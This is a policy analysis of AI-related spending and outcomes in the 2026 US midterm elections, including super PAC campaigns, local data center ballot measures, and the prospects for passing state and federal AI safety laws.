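By 6 November the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on federal races, and the groups favoring restraint had spent $44.4 million. Gage takes these figures from a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, it covers spending for or against candidates reported in Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives larger totals of more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These totals probably include spending outside federal races, such as Leading the Future's $2 million of ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida. The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, may change the tracker's totals.

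The supporters of restraint were well funded, but Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than either side.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million against him, and its ads claimed that his law would "crush innovation" and lead to job losses in the state. Public First and other groups spent $19 million to support him, according to Fortune (2026).

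Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote without significant AI money supporting him. Bores was the only candidate either side had made into a symbol, and he lost even though the side backing him outspent its opponent by more than two to one. On protecting children, jobs and the environment, Lasher told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." It's hard to tell whether the attacks defeated Bores, because Lasher might have won without them.

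If the tracker counts these sums the same way, this primary accounts for about 37% of all the AI money it recorded and two-thirds of the amount by which supporters of restraint outspent the industry.

The victory cost Leading the Future further donations from two of its donors. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after criticizing AI super PACs and defying White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). His win suggests that a state legislator can oppose Trump on AI and still win in a conservative state.

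Both large networks then mostly stayed out of close general-election races. An Intercept analysis of FEC records, cited by HR NEWS, found that by late October they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

### Winners and losers in November

The industry network Leading the Future backed more winners than Public First did, but most of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. NDTV Profit reports that voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, with two races still uncalled, and 10 of Public First's 17. Gage lists three competitive general-election races that Leading the Future entered. It supported the Republican in each, and all three lost.

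South Carolina's Senate race was the most expensive, in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called the Republican senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for stronger protections for children online. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC tied to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the race, though Gage found only $3.2 million in FEC records. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote. Most of the money arrived in the final weeks, when she already looked vulnerable, so her defeat doesn't show that industry support drove voters away.

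Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have a more impressive record. All ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost, or 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is counted twice because both groups opposed him.

| Target | Party | Race | Opposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Husted | Republican | Ohio, Senate | Both groups |
| Roger Marshall | Republican | Kansas, Senate | Tomorrow Together |
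| Juan Ciscomani | Republican | Arizona, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Tom Barrett | Republican | Michigan, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Derrick Van Orden | Republican | Wisconsin, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Rob Bresnahan | Republican | Pennsylvania, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Aaron Flint | Republican | Montana, House | Guardrails Alliance |
| Jay Feely | Republican | Arizona, House | Guardrails Alliance |
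| Laurie Buckhout | Republican | North Carolina, House | Guardrails Alliance |
| Jimmy Gomez | Democrat | California, House | Guardrails Alliance |

Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Both groups launched ads late in the campaign, when polls could already show which Republicans were in trouble. Even if each of the nine had only an 80% chance of losing without the ads, and the races were independent, all nine would have lost about 13% of the time. The actual chance would be higher because a national swing affects every race at once.

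Gomez is the exception, since a swing toward Democrats can't explain a Democratic congressman's defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Only his case, of the ten, suggests that such attacks can work against both parties, but many other things could have decided a single House race.

Will Lawrence, a Democrat who built his campaign on opposing data centers in the district, won Barrett's seat in Michigan. Ynet (2026) counts it among four Republican districts that the campaign for restraint targeted and Democrats won. Lawrence's victory shows that a candidate can win a competitive seat on this platform, but Democrats also won the other three districts, so we can't tell how much the platform helped.

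Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. The Democrats it supported won, including Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the country's best-known state AI laws. Most of the Republicans it supported lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. In Florida's 25th district, Public First and its AI safety donors supported the Republican, Scott Singer. He lost to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, whom the industry-backed Leading the Future had spent over $300,000 supporting in the primaries.

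*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that ads from the two large networks largely avoided AI policy. One of Leading the Future's first ads, for a Texas Republican, praised him as a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI. The networks were trying to elect sympathetic candidates, and ads on any popular subject could help them do that.

Winning candidates may not stay sympathetic to the industry, either. After Leading the Future spent $2 million on ads supporting Donalds, he came out in favor of state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. But the industry doesn't need every politician it helps to agree with it, because stopping a bill takes fewer allies than passing one, and incumbents in safe seats will be in office to help.

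### Data centers on local ballots

Candidates talked much more about data centers than about AI models. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election ads about data centers, almost all of them negative, according to AdImpact, an ad-tracking firm cited in IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. That is more than twice what AdImpact recorded for all the AI super PACs combined. According to Ynet's account of a Politico investigation, no Democratic ad mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle.

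Voters in ten states also decided local measures, and by the most commonly reported count, 40 of 41 went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects are approved, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A later count, in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, had 44 against the industry, one for it and two undecided.

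The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they varied in strictness. Four of the 21 were in the town of Wilmington, where each reversed a separate zoning decision. The table shows how much the Ohio measures differed, using unofficial results from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

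| Place | What voters approved | Share in favor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbard | Ban on all data centers | 76 |
| Trenton | Ban on data centers over 25 megawatts | 80 |
| Perry | Financial guarantees from developers who seek tax breaks, and noise limits | 87 |
| Grove City | A citywide vote on each very large project | 54.6 |
| Sprigg | Zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 53 |

Eleven of the 21 measures were bans, and they passed with an average of about 73% of the vote. Most applied only to large data centers. None of the measures restricts AI models. Most Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will probably go ahead.

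The best evidence of cross-party support comes from towns that usually vote Republican. Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Wilmington are the seats of strongly Republican counties, and each voted against data centers by at least three to one. If 60% of a town's voters were Republicans and everyone else supported a ban, about six in ten Republicans would also have to support it for the ban to win 77% of the vote. A county seat can be less Republican than its county, but Democrats alone could not produce these margins unless the towns vote very differently from the areas around them.

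Voters in Piqua also recalled three city commissioners, with at least 70% voting for removal in each case, after the commission approved a data center for Meta. In Urbana, 73% voted to recall the mayor. Recalls can threaten even officials in safe Republican areas, who have little to fear from a Democratic opponent.

These towns are not a random sample of Ohio, though, because measures usually reach the ballot where a developer has proposed a project or residents have organized against one. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of adults in the state opposed data centers in their communities, well below the average vote for a ban (Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)).

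### How much of the result was about AI?

The most quoted figure about AI and the election comes from NBC News' exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) breaks this down into 23% "crucial" and 33% "major". Because the question combines AI with data centers, a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction would give the same answer. It also doesn't record which way the issue influenced their votes.

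In a poll reported by CBS News (2026) that let voters call several factors important, roughly nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, about the same share as for the cost of living. More than half called corruption "crucial", over twice the share for AI and data centers. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1% named AI and data centers as the single most important issue, according to the Cato Institute.

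The share of voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor barely changes from state to state. It was 57% in Texas, 53% in Mississippi and 55% in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Husted "the face of data centers". If a campaign that concentrated on data centers had made the issue much more important to voters, Ohio's share should be clearly higher than the others.

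Voters nationwide had many other reasons to swing to the Democrats. Trump's approval was 38% in early exit polls. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of voters said his policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voters supported the Democratic candidate. Many also blamed the war with Iran and his tariffs for higher prices.

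Some evidence suggests that data centers added to the swing. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article in The Conversation, reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 adults about data centers and their voting plans. Opponents of data centers favored the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the analysis controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits. But two moderate Republicans with the same background can differ in how angry they are with Trump, and that anger could affect both their vote and their opinion of an industry he supports.

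Most Republicans who opposed a data center in their area voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The issue could still have decided a close race. Brown beat Husted by 4.9 points, so data centers would have decided that race if they moved about one voter in forty from Husted to Brown. That seems possible, but no exit poll measured it. A swing of that size couldn't explain the change in South Carolina since 2024, which was far larger.

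### Republicans argue over the defeat

Some Republicans blamed the party's technology donors. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told the journalists Miller and Morris that the party should send these donors back to Silicon Valley. He wants the party to keep its distance from Musk, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and David Sacks. Amy Kremer of Humans First said Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their own voters. The right-wing activist Laura Loomer predicted that the technology companies would go back to supporting the left.

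Other Republicans think the party's arguments failed. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". A strategist who works with technology groups complained that Republicans had explained their policies badly. If the party agrees, it could keep its donors and policies and look for a better message.

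Trump has shown no sign of breaking with the industry. On election night he suggested Republican voters hadn't liked some of the candidates he endorsed. Days later he threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas, which implies he still wants them built at home. Republican committees and campaign groups received more than $600 million from technology donors, according to Miller and Morris. A candidate who rejects that money would have to replace it before 2028.

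The companies may weaken the alliance themselves. Meta and Palantir have hired lobbyists with closer ties to Democrats, and OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, whose father leads the Senate Democrats. If the industry moves toward the party in power in Congress, some Democrats may become less eager for restraint and some Republicans freer to support it.

### A party label or a warning?

The election brought opposition to data centers closer to being identified with one party. Democrats made it a campaign theme, while Trump said communities that refused data centers would end up "backwards and poor". A poll that Hart Research conducted for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). Climate Power wants Democrats to use the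 issue, so the exact figure may be unreliable. Republicans who want limits now risk appearing to concede that the Democrats were right.

The losses also removed potential Republican partners. Public First had hoped for champions in both parties, but the new Congress will include its most prominent Democrats and few of the new Republicans it tried to elect. Democratic winners also have more ambitious plans. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, which Republicans will find easier to attack than a rule on power bills.

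Still, some Republican politicians responded to the pressure before the election. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new data center permits. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate, also changed his position. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, argued that his pause existed "in name only" and promised a moratorium of her own. Abbott and Paxton both lost, and other Republicans could conclude either that they should change position earlier or that they gain nothing by copying the Democrats.

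The warning was clearer to local officials, who saw colleagues lose their jobs over particular projects, than to members of Congress. Hardly any race was openly decided over audits, licensing or a pause, and the two networks most concerned with those policies rarely ran ads about them. A Republican senator can therefore oppose a local data center and vote against every limit on AI developers without contradicting anything voters decided in November.

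Ohio, which Trump carried in three presidential elections, may soon provide a better test. A campaign group, Conserve Ohio, is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment banning large data centers, and it hopes for a vote in 2027. If Republican leaders campaign against the ban and Republican counties still vote for it, opposition to data centers will have held up there despite the leaders' position.

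## From blocking bills to passing them

The groups that twice stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws in 2025 never had to agree on what those laws should contain. Senator Rand Paul and the longshore workers' union could both oppose the moratorium because defeating it left the law unchanged. A coalition that wants a new law has to agree on one text, and each clause can give some member a reason to leave.

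Suppose a coalition has ten members, and each has a 5% chance of finding any given clause unacceptable. If their objections are independent, a bill with one clause keeps all ten members about 60% of the time, and a bill with five clauses only about 8% of the time. Real coalitions usually do better, because members put up with clauses they dislike to get the ones they want, and a well-chosen clause can bring in new members. But this bargaining takes time, and a bill's supporters have to win at every veto point.

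The letters from state attorneys general may reflect this difficulty. In May 2025, 40 of them asked Congress to reject the moratorium, and 36 opposed preemption that November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes a bipartisan letter from September 2026. Its 26 signatories asked Congress to prohibit preemption and also to let state officials enforce federal AI rules. Fewer may have signed because some attorneys general who oppose preemption did not want new federal rules. But the drop may also be because Republicans who opposed preemption were by then opposing Trump's executive order as well.

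### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have all passed laws on frontier developers. Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in each state, so none of these laws depended on Republican votes. The table shows how many Republicans voted for three of them anyway.

| Law | Chamber | Vote | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
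| California SB 53 (2025) | Assembly | 59–7 | 4 of 20 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Senate | 29–8 | Probably 2 of 10 at most |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | House | 110–0 | At least 32 of 40 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Senate | 52–5 | At least 12 of 19 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | House | 131–17 | At least 29 of 49 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Senate | 32–4 | At least 7 of 11 |

Only the first figure comes from a list of votes by name, in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). The others are estimates from the vote totals and the number of seats each party held. The Illinois and Connecticut estimates assume that every Democrat voted yes, so the true Republican numbers could be higher. The California Senate estimate assumes that all eight votes against came from Republicans.

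SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and sets up a system for reporting serious incidents to the state. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists two sponsors, both Democrats. The state Senate first passed the bill 37–0 in May 2025, when it was mainly about public cloud computing and whistleblower protections. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists all ten Republican senators among the yes votes. The bill's title still described it that way in July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the safety plans that summer. When the amended bill returned to the Senate in September, eight senators voted against it.

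In the Assembly, four Republicans voted for the amended bill, seven voted against it and nine didn't vote. Not voting had the same effect as a no, because a bill needs votes from 41 of the 80 members to pass. No Democrat voted against it. Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025) shows that three Republicans had supported the earlier version in committee on 1 July, and one of them, Macedo, opposed the final version. Republicans may have preferred protecting whistleblowers to putting new duties on companies. But their party's leaders in Washington had begun attacking state AI laws that summer, which could have changed some votes regardless of the bill's text.

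Wiener's safety rules became weaker before they passed. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces an earlier version that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, which the final law does not require. According to the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and stopped cities from writing their own rules for frontier developers. If these concessions were meant to win Republican votes, they won very few. Wiener didn't need those votes, but he needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his 2024 bill and signed this one.

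New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had similar power over the RAISE Act. Both chambers passed it in June 2025 despite last-minute lobbying by technology companies, while a broader bill on transparency and discrimination passed the state Senate but died in the Assembly, according to City & State (2025). MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explained that Hochul could negotiate changes to the RAISE Act in exchange for her signature. The version she signed that December was close to California's law. In both states, the Democratic governor could demand more changes than the Republican minority could.

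Illinois's law goes further than California's but won far more Republican votes. It requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors starting in 2028, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the first such state requirement. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, objected that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The Democratic sponsors kept the audits but rewrote the clause to specify who could conduct them, what they should cover and how to protect trade secrets.

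Other amendments delayed the audits by a year and made clear that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that the changes responded to requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants AI regulation. Curran complained about careless drafting, which legislators could fix without giving up the audits, while a Republican who opposed any new duty on companies would have been harder to satisfy.

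OpenAI and Anthropic also helped by supporting the bill throughout, and OpenAI said it wanted a national standard for the most capable models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws have in effect created one, because developers release the same models nationwide. But TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still opposed the audits after the amendments. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a group of startups, complained that adding audits broke with the plan for three states to use the same framework.

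Illinois Republicans couldn't have stopped the bill, so they had little to lose by voting for it, and they got some of the amendments they wanted. But that can't be the whole explanation, because California's Republicans were just as outnumbered and most of them didn't vote for their state's bill. Illinois also voted eight months later, after Anthropic had said its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that many of the law's requirements were modest relative to the technology. He wondered whether laws like it would lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm.

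### Clauses that lose votes and clauses that win them

State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, took three years to pass Connecticut's law. His early bills concentrated on algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, health care and housing, according to Pluribus News. The first passed the state Senate in 2024 and died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Maroney told Pluribus News that in 2025 he gave up what he considered the important parts to win a strong bipartisan vote in the Senate, which he hoped would help in the House. He didn't need the Republican votes, however, and he still had no deal with the governor. House leaders never brought the bill to the floor.

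In 2026 he got one by combining several proposals into a longer bill. The final version ran to 67 pages and included some proposals that Lamont had asked for, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. It covers frontier developers, chatbots, young people's use of social media, and a "sandbox" that helps companies test new technologies, according to CT Mirror (2026). A legislator with no interest in frontier models could therefore vote for it to protect children or help local businesses. The newspaper's headline referred to heavy Republican opposition, but its article called the opposition limited, and the vote totals in CT Mirror support the article.

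Colorado's experience was almost the reverse. Its 2024 AI Act, which the Democrat Manny Rutinel sponsored, would have required risk assessments to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and lending. It passed but never took effect, because the state replaced it with a milder law in May 2026. A coalition that passes a law has to hold together until the law takes effect, and Colorado's had to withstand industry pressure and a federal lawsuit before then.

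In three Democratic states, a broad AI bill covering discrimination either failed or didn't last, while narrower bills about catastrophic risk became law. This fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that bills about discrimination revive old party disputes. But party can't be the main reason the broad bills failed, since Democrats controlled all three states. Those bills also put duties on employers, landlords and lenders, whereas a law on frontier developers affects only a handful of companies. Two of the biggest supported the Illinois bill.

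### Republican-led states

Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote Utah's frontier AI bill, which closely resembles SB 53 and also protects employees who disclose problems. Republicans control the Utah legislature, so the bill didn't need Democratic votes, but Fiefia withdrew it in 2026. The most obvious explanation is that the White House had pressed him to drop it, though he had publicly resisted that pressure and may also have run out of time or votes.

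Utah lawmakers are also considering whether to make audits mandatory. At a panel Keith covered, Fiefia said lawmakers want to stop companies from choosing and paying friendly auditors but don't want to expand government. These aims conflict, because the simplest way to make auditors independent is for a public body to appoint them. Utah Republicans would have to accept either a larger state role or weaker audits. Illinois Democrats had less trouble with this because few of them object to state oversight.

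Laws protecting a person's likeness have been much easier to pass. Tennessee's ELVIS Act on voice cloning passed the state's Republican-controlled legislature in 2024 without a vote against it. The music industry, which backed the act, is a major employer in Nashville, and no comparable local industry depends on cloning voices. The act also needs no new agency, and it protects a person's voice, which people already think of as their own.

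Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, focused on the same kinds of limits. In December 2025 he proposed parental controls on chatbots, protection against the unauthorized use of a person's likeness, and rules to keep data centers from raising other customers' power bills. Texas, also under Republican control, passed a general AI law in 2025 that forbids building or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. The law's sponsor first proposed a much broader bill. The final law doesn't require frontier developers to publish safety plans or hire auditors.

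Republican states are therefore willing to restrict AI, but mostly by banning particular harms. If Fiefia's bill passes in 2027, it will be the first good evidence that a Republican legislature will put SB 53-style duties on developers. For now, the spread of such laws depends more on Democratic gains. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more states in November and will hold 30 governorships.

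### Bills in Congress

Republican support varies widely across the bills and proposals in the table. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

| Measure | What it would do | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | Make online platforms guard against certain harms to children | Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) |
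| GUARD Act | Ban companion chatbots for minors | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Require advanced models to go through a federal testing program before release | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Deal with the emergency shutdown of AI systems | Members of both parties |
| Cantwell's framework | Set enforceable safety standards, audits and incident reports | Cantwell (D) |
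| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator is ready | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |
| Data center moratorium | Pause the building of new data centers | Sanders (I) |

The Kids Online Safety Act has by far the best voting record. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024. Two Republicans, Paul and Mike Lee of Utah, and one Democrat, Ron Wyden of Oregon, voted against it, while at least 41 Republicans voted for it. It died in the House without a floor vote after Republican leaders there raised free speech concerns. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, reintroduced it in 2025, but it had still not passed at the end of 2026, partly because the parties disagreed about whether it should override state laws.

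Paul was one of the strongest Republican opponents of the 2025 moratorium, but he also opposed the children's bill. Both positions fit a general dislike of federal power. Supporters of restraint can rely on him to help defend state laws, but he probably won't help them write a federal one.

The act only partly limits AI. It mainly covers the design of social media and similar services, including their recommendation software, and might not cover a stand-alone chatbot. The GUARD Act addresses chatbots directly, but because it would ban a product for minors, the dispute over age checks and privacy is harder to avoid. Senators' votes for the broader children's bill are therefore encouraging for the GUARD Act but don't guarantee it similar support.

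Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would go further than any state law on frontier developers, because companies couldn't release an advanced model without taking part in its program. Hawley, a prominent Republican, has therefore endorsed something close to licensing. But a bill needs only one sponsor from each party to be called bipartisan, and this one may have few other Republican supporters. The label may also overstate Republican support for the AI Kill Switch Act, which the National Law Review lists among the bipartisan proposals that have an advantage because of the filibuster. Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, both possible Democratic candidates for president, called for kill switches in September. If Democrats make the idea a theme of the 2028 campaign, some Republicans may find it harder to support.

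On 23 September, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known House cosponsors include Ro Khanna and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left of the Democratic Party. Bannon has signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but a Republican who agrees with him might still oppose creating a new federal department. A bill containing only the ban would probably attract more conservatives, but it would not specify who enforces the ban.

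Cantwell has published six principles rather than a bill, so members of both parties have not had to vote on specific provisions. As committee chair she could schedule the bill she wants, but she has opposed a comprehensive federal law that overrides state AI laws, according to WilmerHale. That position holds together the coalition that defended state laws. It also rules out the concession most likely to attract business-minded Republicans, so Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may have to go ahead without its Republican co-author.

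### Counting votes in the new Congress

The next table assumes that Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, that all of them vote for a bill, and that every member of Congress votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

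If officials certify the Minnesota recount, Democrats will have 260 House seats and need 30 Republicans for an override. An override would still be harder in the Senate, where it would need 11 of the 44 Republicans. That is a quarter of them, compared with less than a fifth of Republicans in the House.

Absences can help override a veto but not end a filibuster. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes no matter how many senators are present, so a Republican's absence has the same effect as a no vote. An override takes two-thirds of those voting. If 16 Republican senators stayed away, the 56 Democrats would be exactly two-thirds of the remaining 84 and could override a veto in the Senate without Republican votes. It is hard to imagine 16 senators doing this together, but a few who didn't want to defy Trump openly could lower the number of votes needed by staying away.

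Democrats probably would not all vote together. The National Law Review notes that they differ over licensing, federal charters, liability and taxes. Each Democratic senator who opposes a bill raises the number of Republican votes it needs by one. If three Democrats opposed a data center moratorium because construction unions in their states wanted the work, its supporters would need seven Republicans to end a filibuster and 14 to override a veto.

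Hawley is the only Republican senator in this count who has clearly endorsed a binding federal limit on frontier developers. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won reelection with help from Public First, but the group's spending doesn't commit him to its bills. If both are counted, supporters would have two of the four Republicans they need to end a filibuster and two of the 11 they need to override a veto. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Paul both opposed the 2025 moratorium, but neither has shown that he wants federal rules in its place.

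Some of the Republicans who helped block preemption in 2025 won't be in the Senate in 2027. Cynthia Lummis, who wanted any federal standard to be a floor, didn't run for reelection. John Cornyn, who had doubts about the moratorium, lost the Republican nomination in Texas to Ken Paxton. Blackburn ran for governor of Tennessee and would have to give up her Senate seat if she won. Counting the senators who opposed preemption in 2025 would therefore overstate support for restraint in 2027, even if all of them had wanted federal rules.

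Three House Republicans have publicly worked with Democrats, though none has promised to vote for a particular restraint over Trump's objections. Jay Obernolte wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In November, Celeste Maloy of Utah and two Democrats released an outline of a technology bill. If all three Republicans supported a frontier bill, an override would still need 28 more Republicans. Moran's caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties, so even if half were Republicans, they would probably fall well short of 31.

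The numbers look much better for children's online safety. When the Kids Online Safety Act had 75 cosponsors, the Senate had only 47 Democrats, so at least 28 cosponsors were Republicans. Republicans then lost a net nine seats. If every lost seat had belonged to a cosponsor, about 19 Republican supporters would remain, still more than the 11 needed for an override. Some of those 19 may have retired and been replaced by Republicans with other views, and cosponsoring a bill is easier than voting against a President of one's own party. But supporters might not need an override, since Trump's order on state AI laws exempts child safety and his framework proposed federal protections for children.

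Limits on chip exports may have similar support. House leaders of both parties want them in the defense bill, and Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has published records of the administration's approvals for Chinese buyers. But export limits restrict who can build advanced AI abroad and would do little to slow American developers.

Protections for children and for people's voices and likenesses have most reliably won votes from both parties, including in Republican-run states and, for children's online safety, in the U.S. Senate. Requirements for safety plans, incident reports and audits have won many Republican votes in Illinois and Connecticut, but only in legislatures where Democrats could have passed them alone. Federal testing of AI systems before release has at least one prominent Republican sponsor, but it hasn't had a floor vote that would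 show how many other Republicans support it. A national data center moratorium and a ban on superintelligence haven't had floor votes either, and their main sponsors in Congress are on the left.

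## Whether partisan division would stall AI restraint

Even if every Democrat in the new Congress votes for a limit on AI developers, the limit will need some Republican votes to get past a filibuster and many more to survive a veto. Some people conclude that partisan division would leave AI development unchecked. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI restraint becomes a partisan issue.
2. Congress deadlocks on partisan issues.
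3. If Congress is deadlocked, there is no effective restraint.
4. Without restraint, AI advances as fast as is technically possible.

Data centers have become a more partisan issue than safety tests, so AI restraint is already partisan for some limits and not for others. The argument that party division would stall restraint also depends on its other premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give the whole chain only about 41%. But restraint could also stall for other reasons, since Congress might fail to limit AI even if the parties agreed.

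### How often Congress deadlocks

In *Polarized We Govern?*, Binder (2014) measured how often Congress and the President leave major issues unresolved. She used unsigned editorials in *The New York Times* to list the issues before each Congress from 1947 to 2012. An issue counted as salient if the newspaper wrote about it at least four times during a two-year Congress. The table shows the share of salient issues on which Congress and the President had not acted by the end of four of these Congresses. The 2009–10 figure is an estimate based on Binder's comparison with 2011–12.

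| Congress | Party control | Salient issues unresolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Republican for a few months, then divided | 34 |
| 2003–04 | Republican | 60 |
| 2009–10 | Democratic | About 42 |
| 2011–12 | Divided | 71 |

Deadlock was more common when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed. Whether one party held both Congress and the presidency mattered less, and that effect fell just short of statistical significance. Publicity helped only a little, as Congress left about 43% of the most discussed issues unresolved over the whole period, compared with 54% of the least discussed.

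Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the House and Senate should disagree less than they did in 2011–12, when each party held one. That makes it easier to send the President a bill, but he could still refuse to sign it.

Binder measured how polarized each Congress was as a whole, so her figures can't show how much being associated with one party hurts a particular issue. She also counted half-measures as action. In 2012, for example, Congress renewed highway programs for two years instead of the usual six. By the same standard, a federal law that only made AI companies publish safety plans would count as a success.

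In *Non-Party Government*, James Curry and Frances Lee examined the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that the coalitions behind recent laws were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. They also tracked majority parties' priorities over three decades. According to Maryland Today, the majority clearly achieved only 10 of 254 priorities without help from the minority party's members and top leaders.

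Those 10 are 4% of the 254 priorities, but partisan bills probably succeed somewhat more often, because the minority supported some of the 254. If half of the priorities had faced united opposition, about 8% of that half would have succeeded.

Major laws also tend to pass with votes from the minority party. Of the important laws passed since 2012, 90% had votes from at least a tenth of the minority party and 64% had votes from most of it, according to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*. The Niskanen Center reports that 90% of landmark laws since 2010 had support from most of the minority party in at least one chamber. Congress passes only about 12 important laws every two years, so a bill on frontier developers would also have to compete with other bills for time.

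These percentages describe laws that passed, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a bipartisan bill is to pass. But judging from them, Democrats probably couldn't limit AI developers without Republican help.

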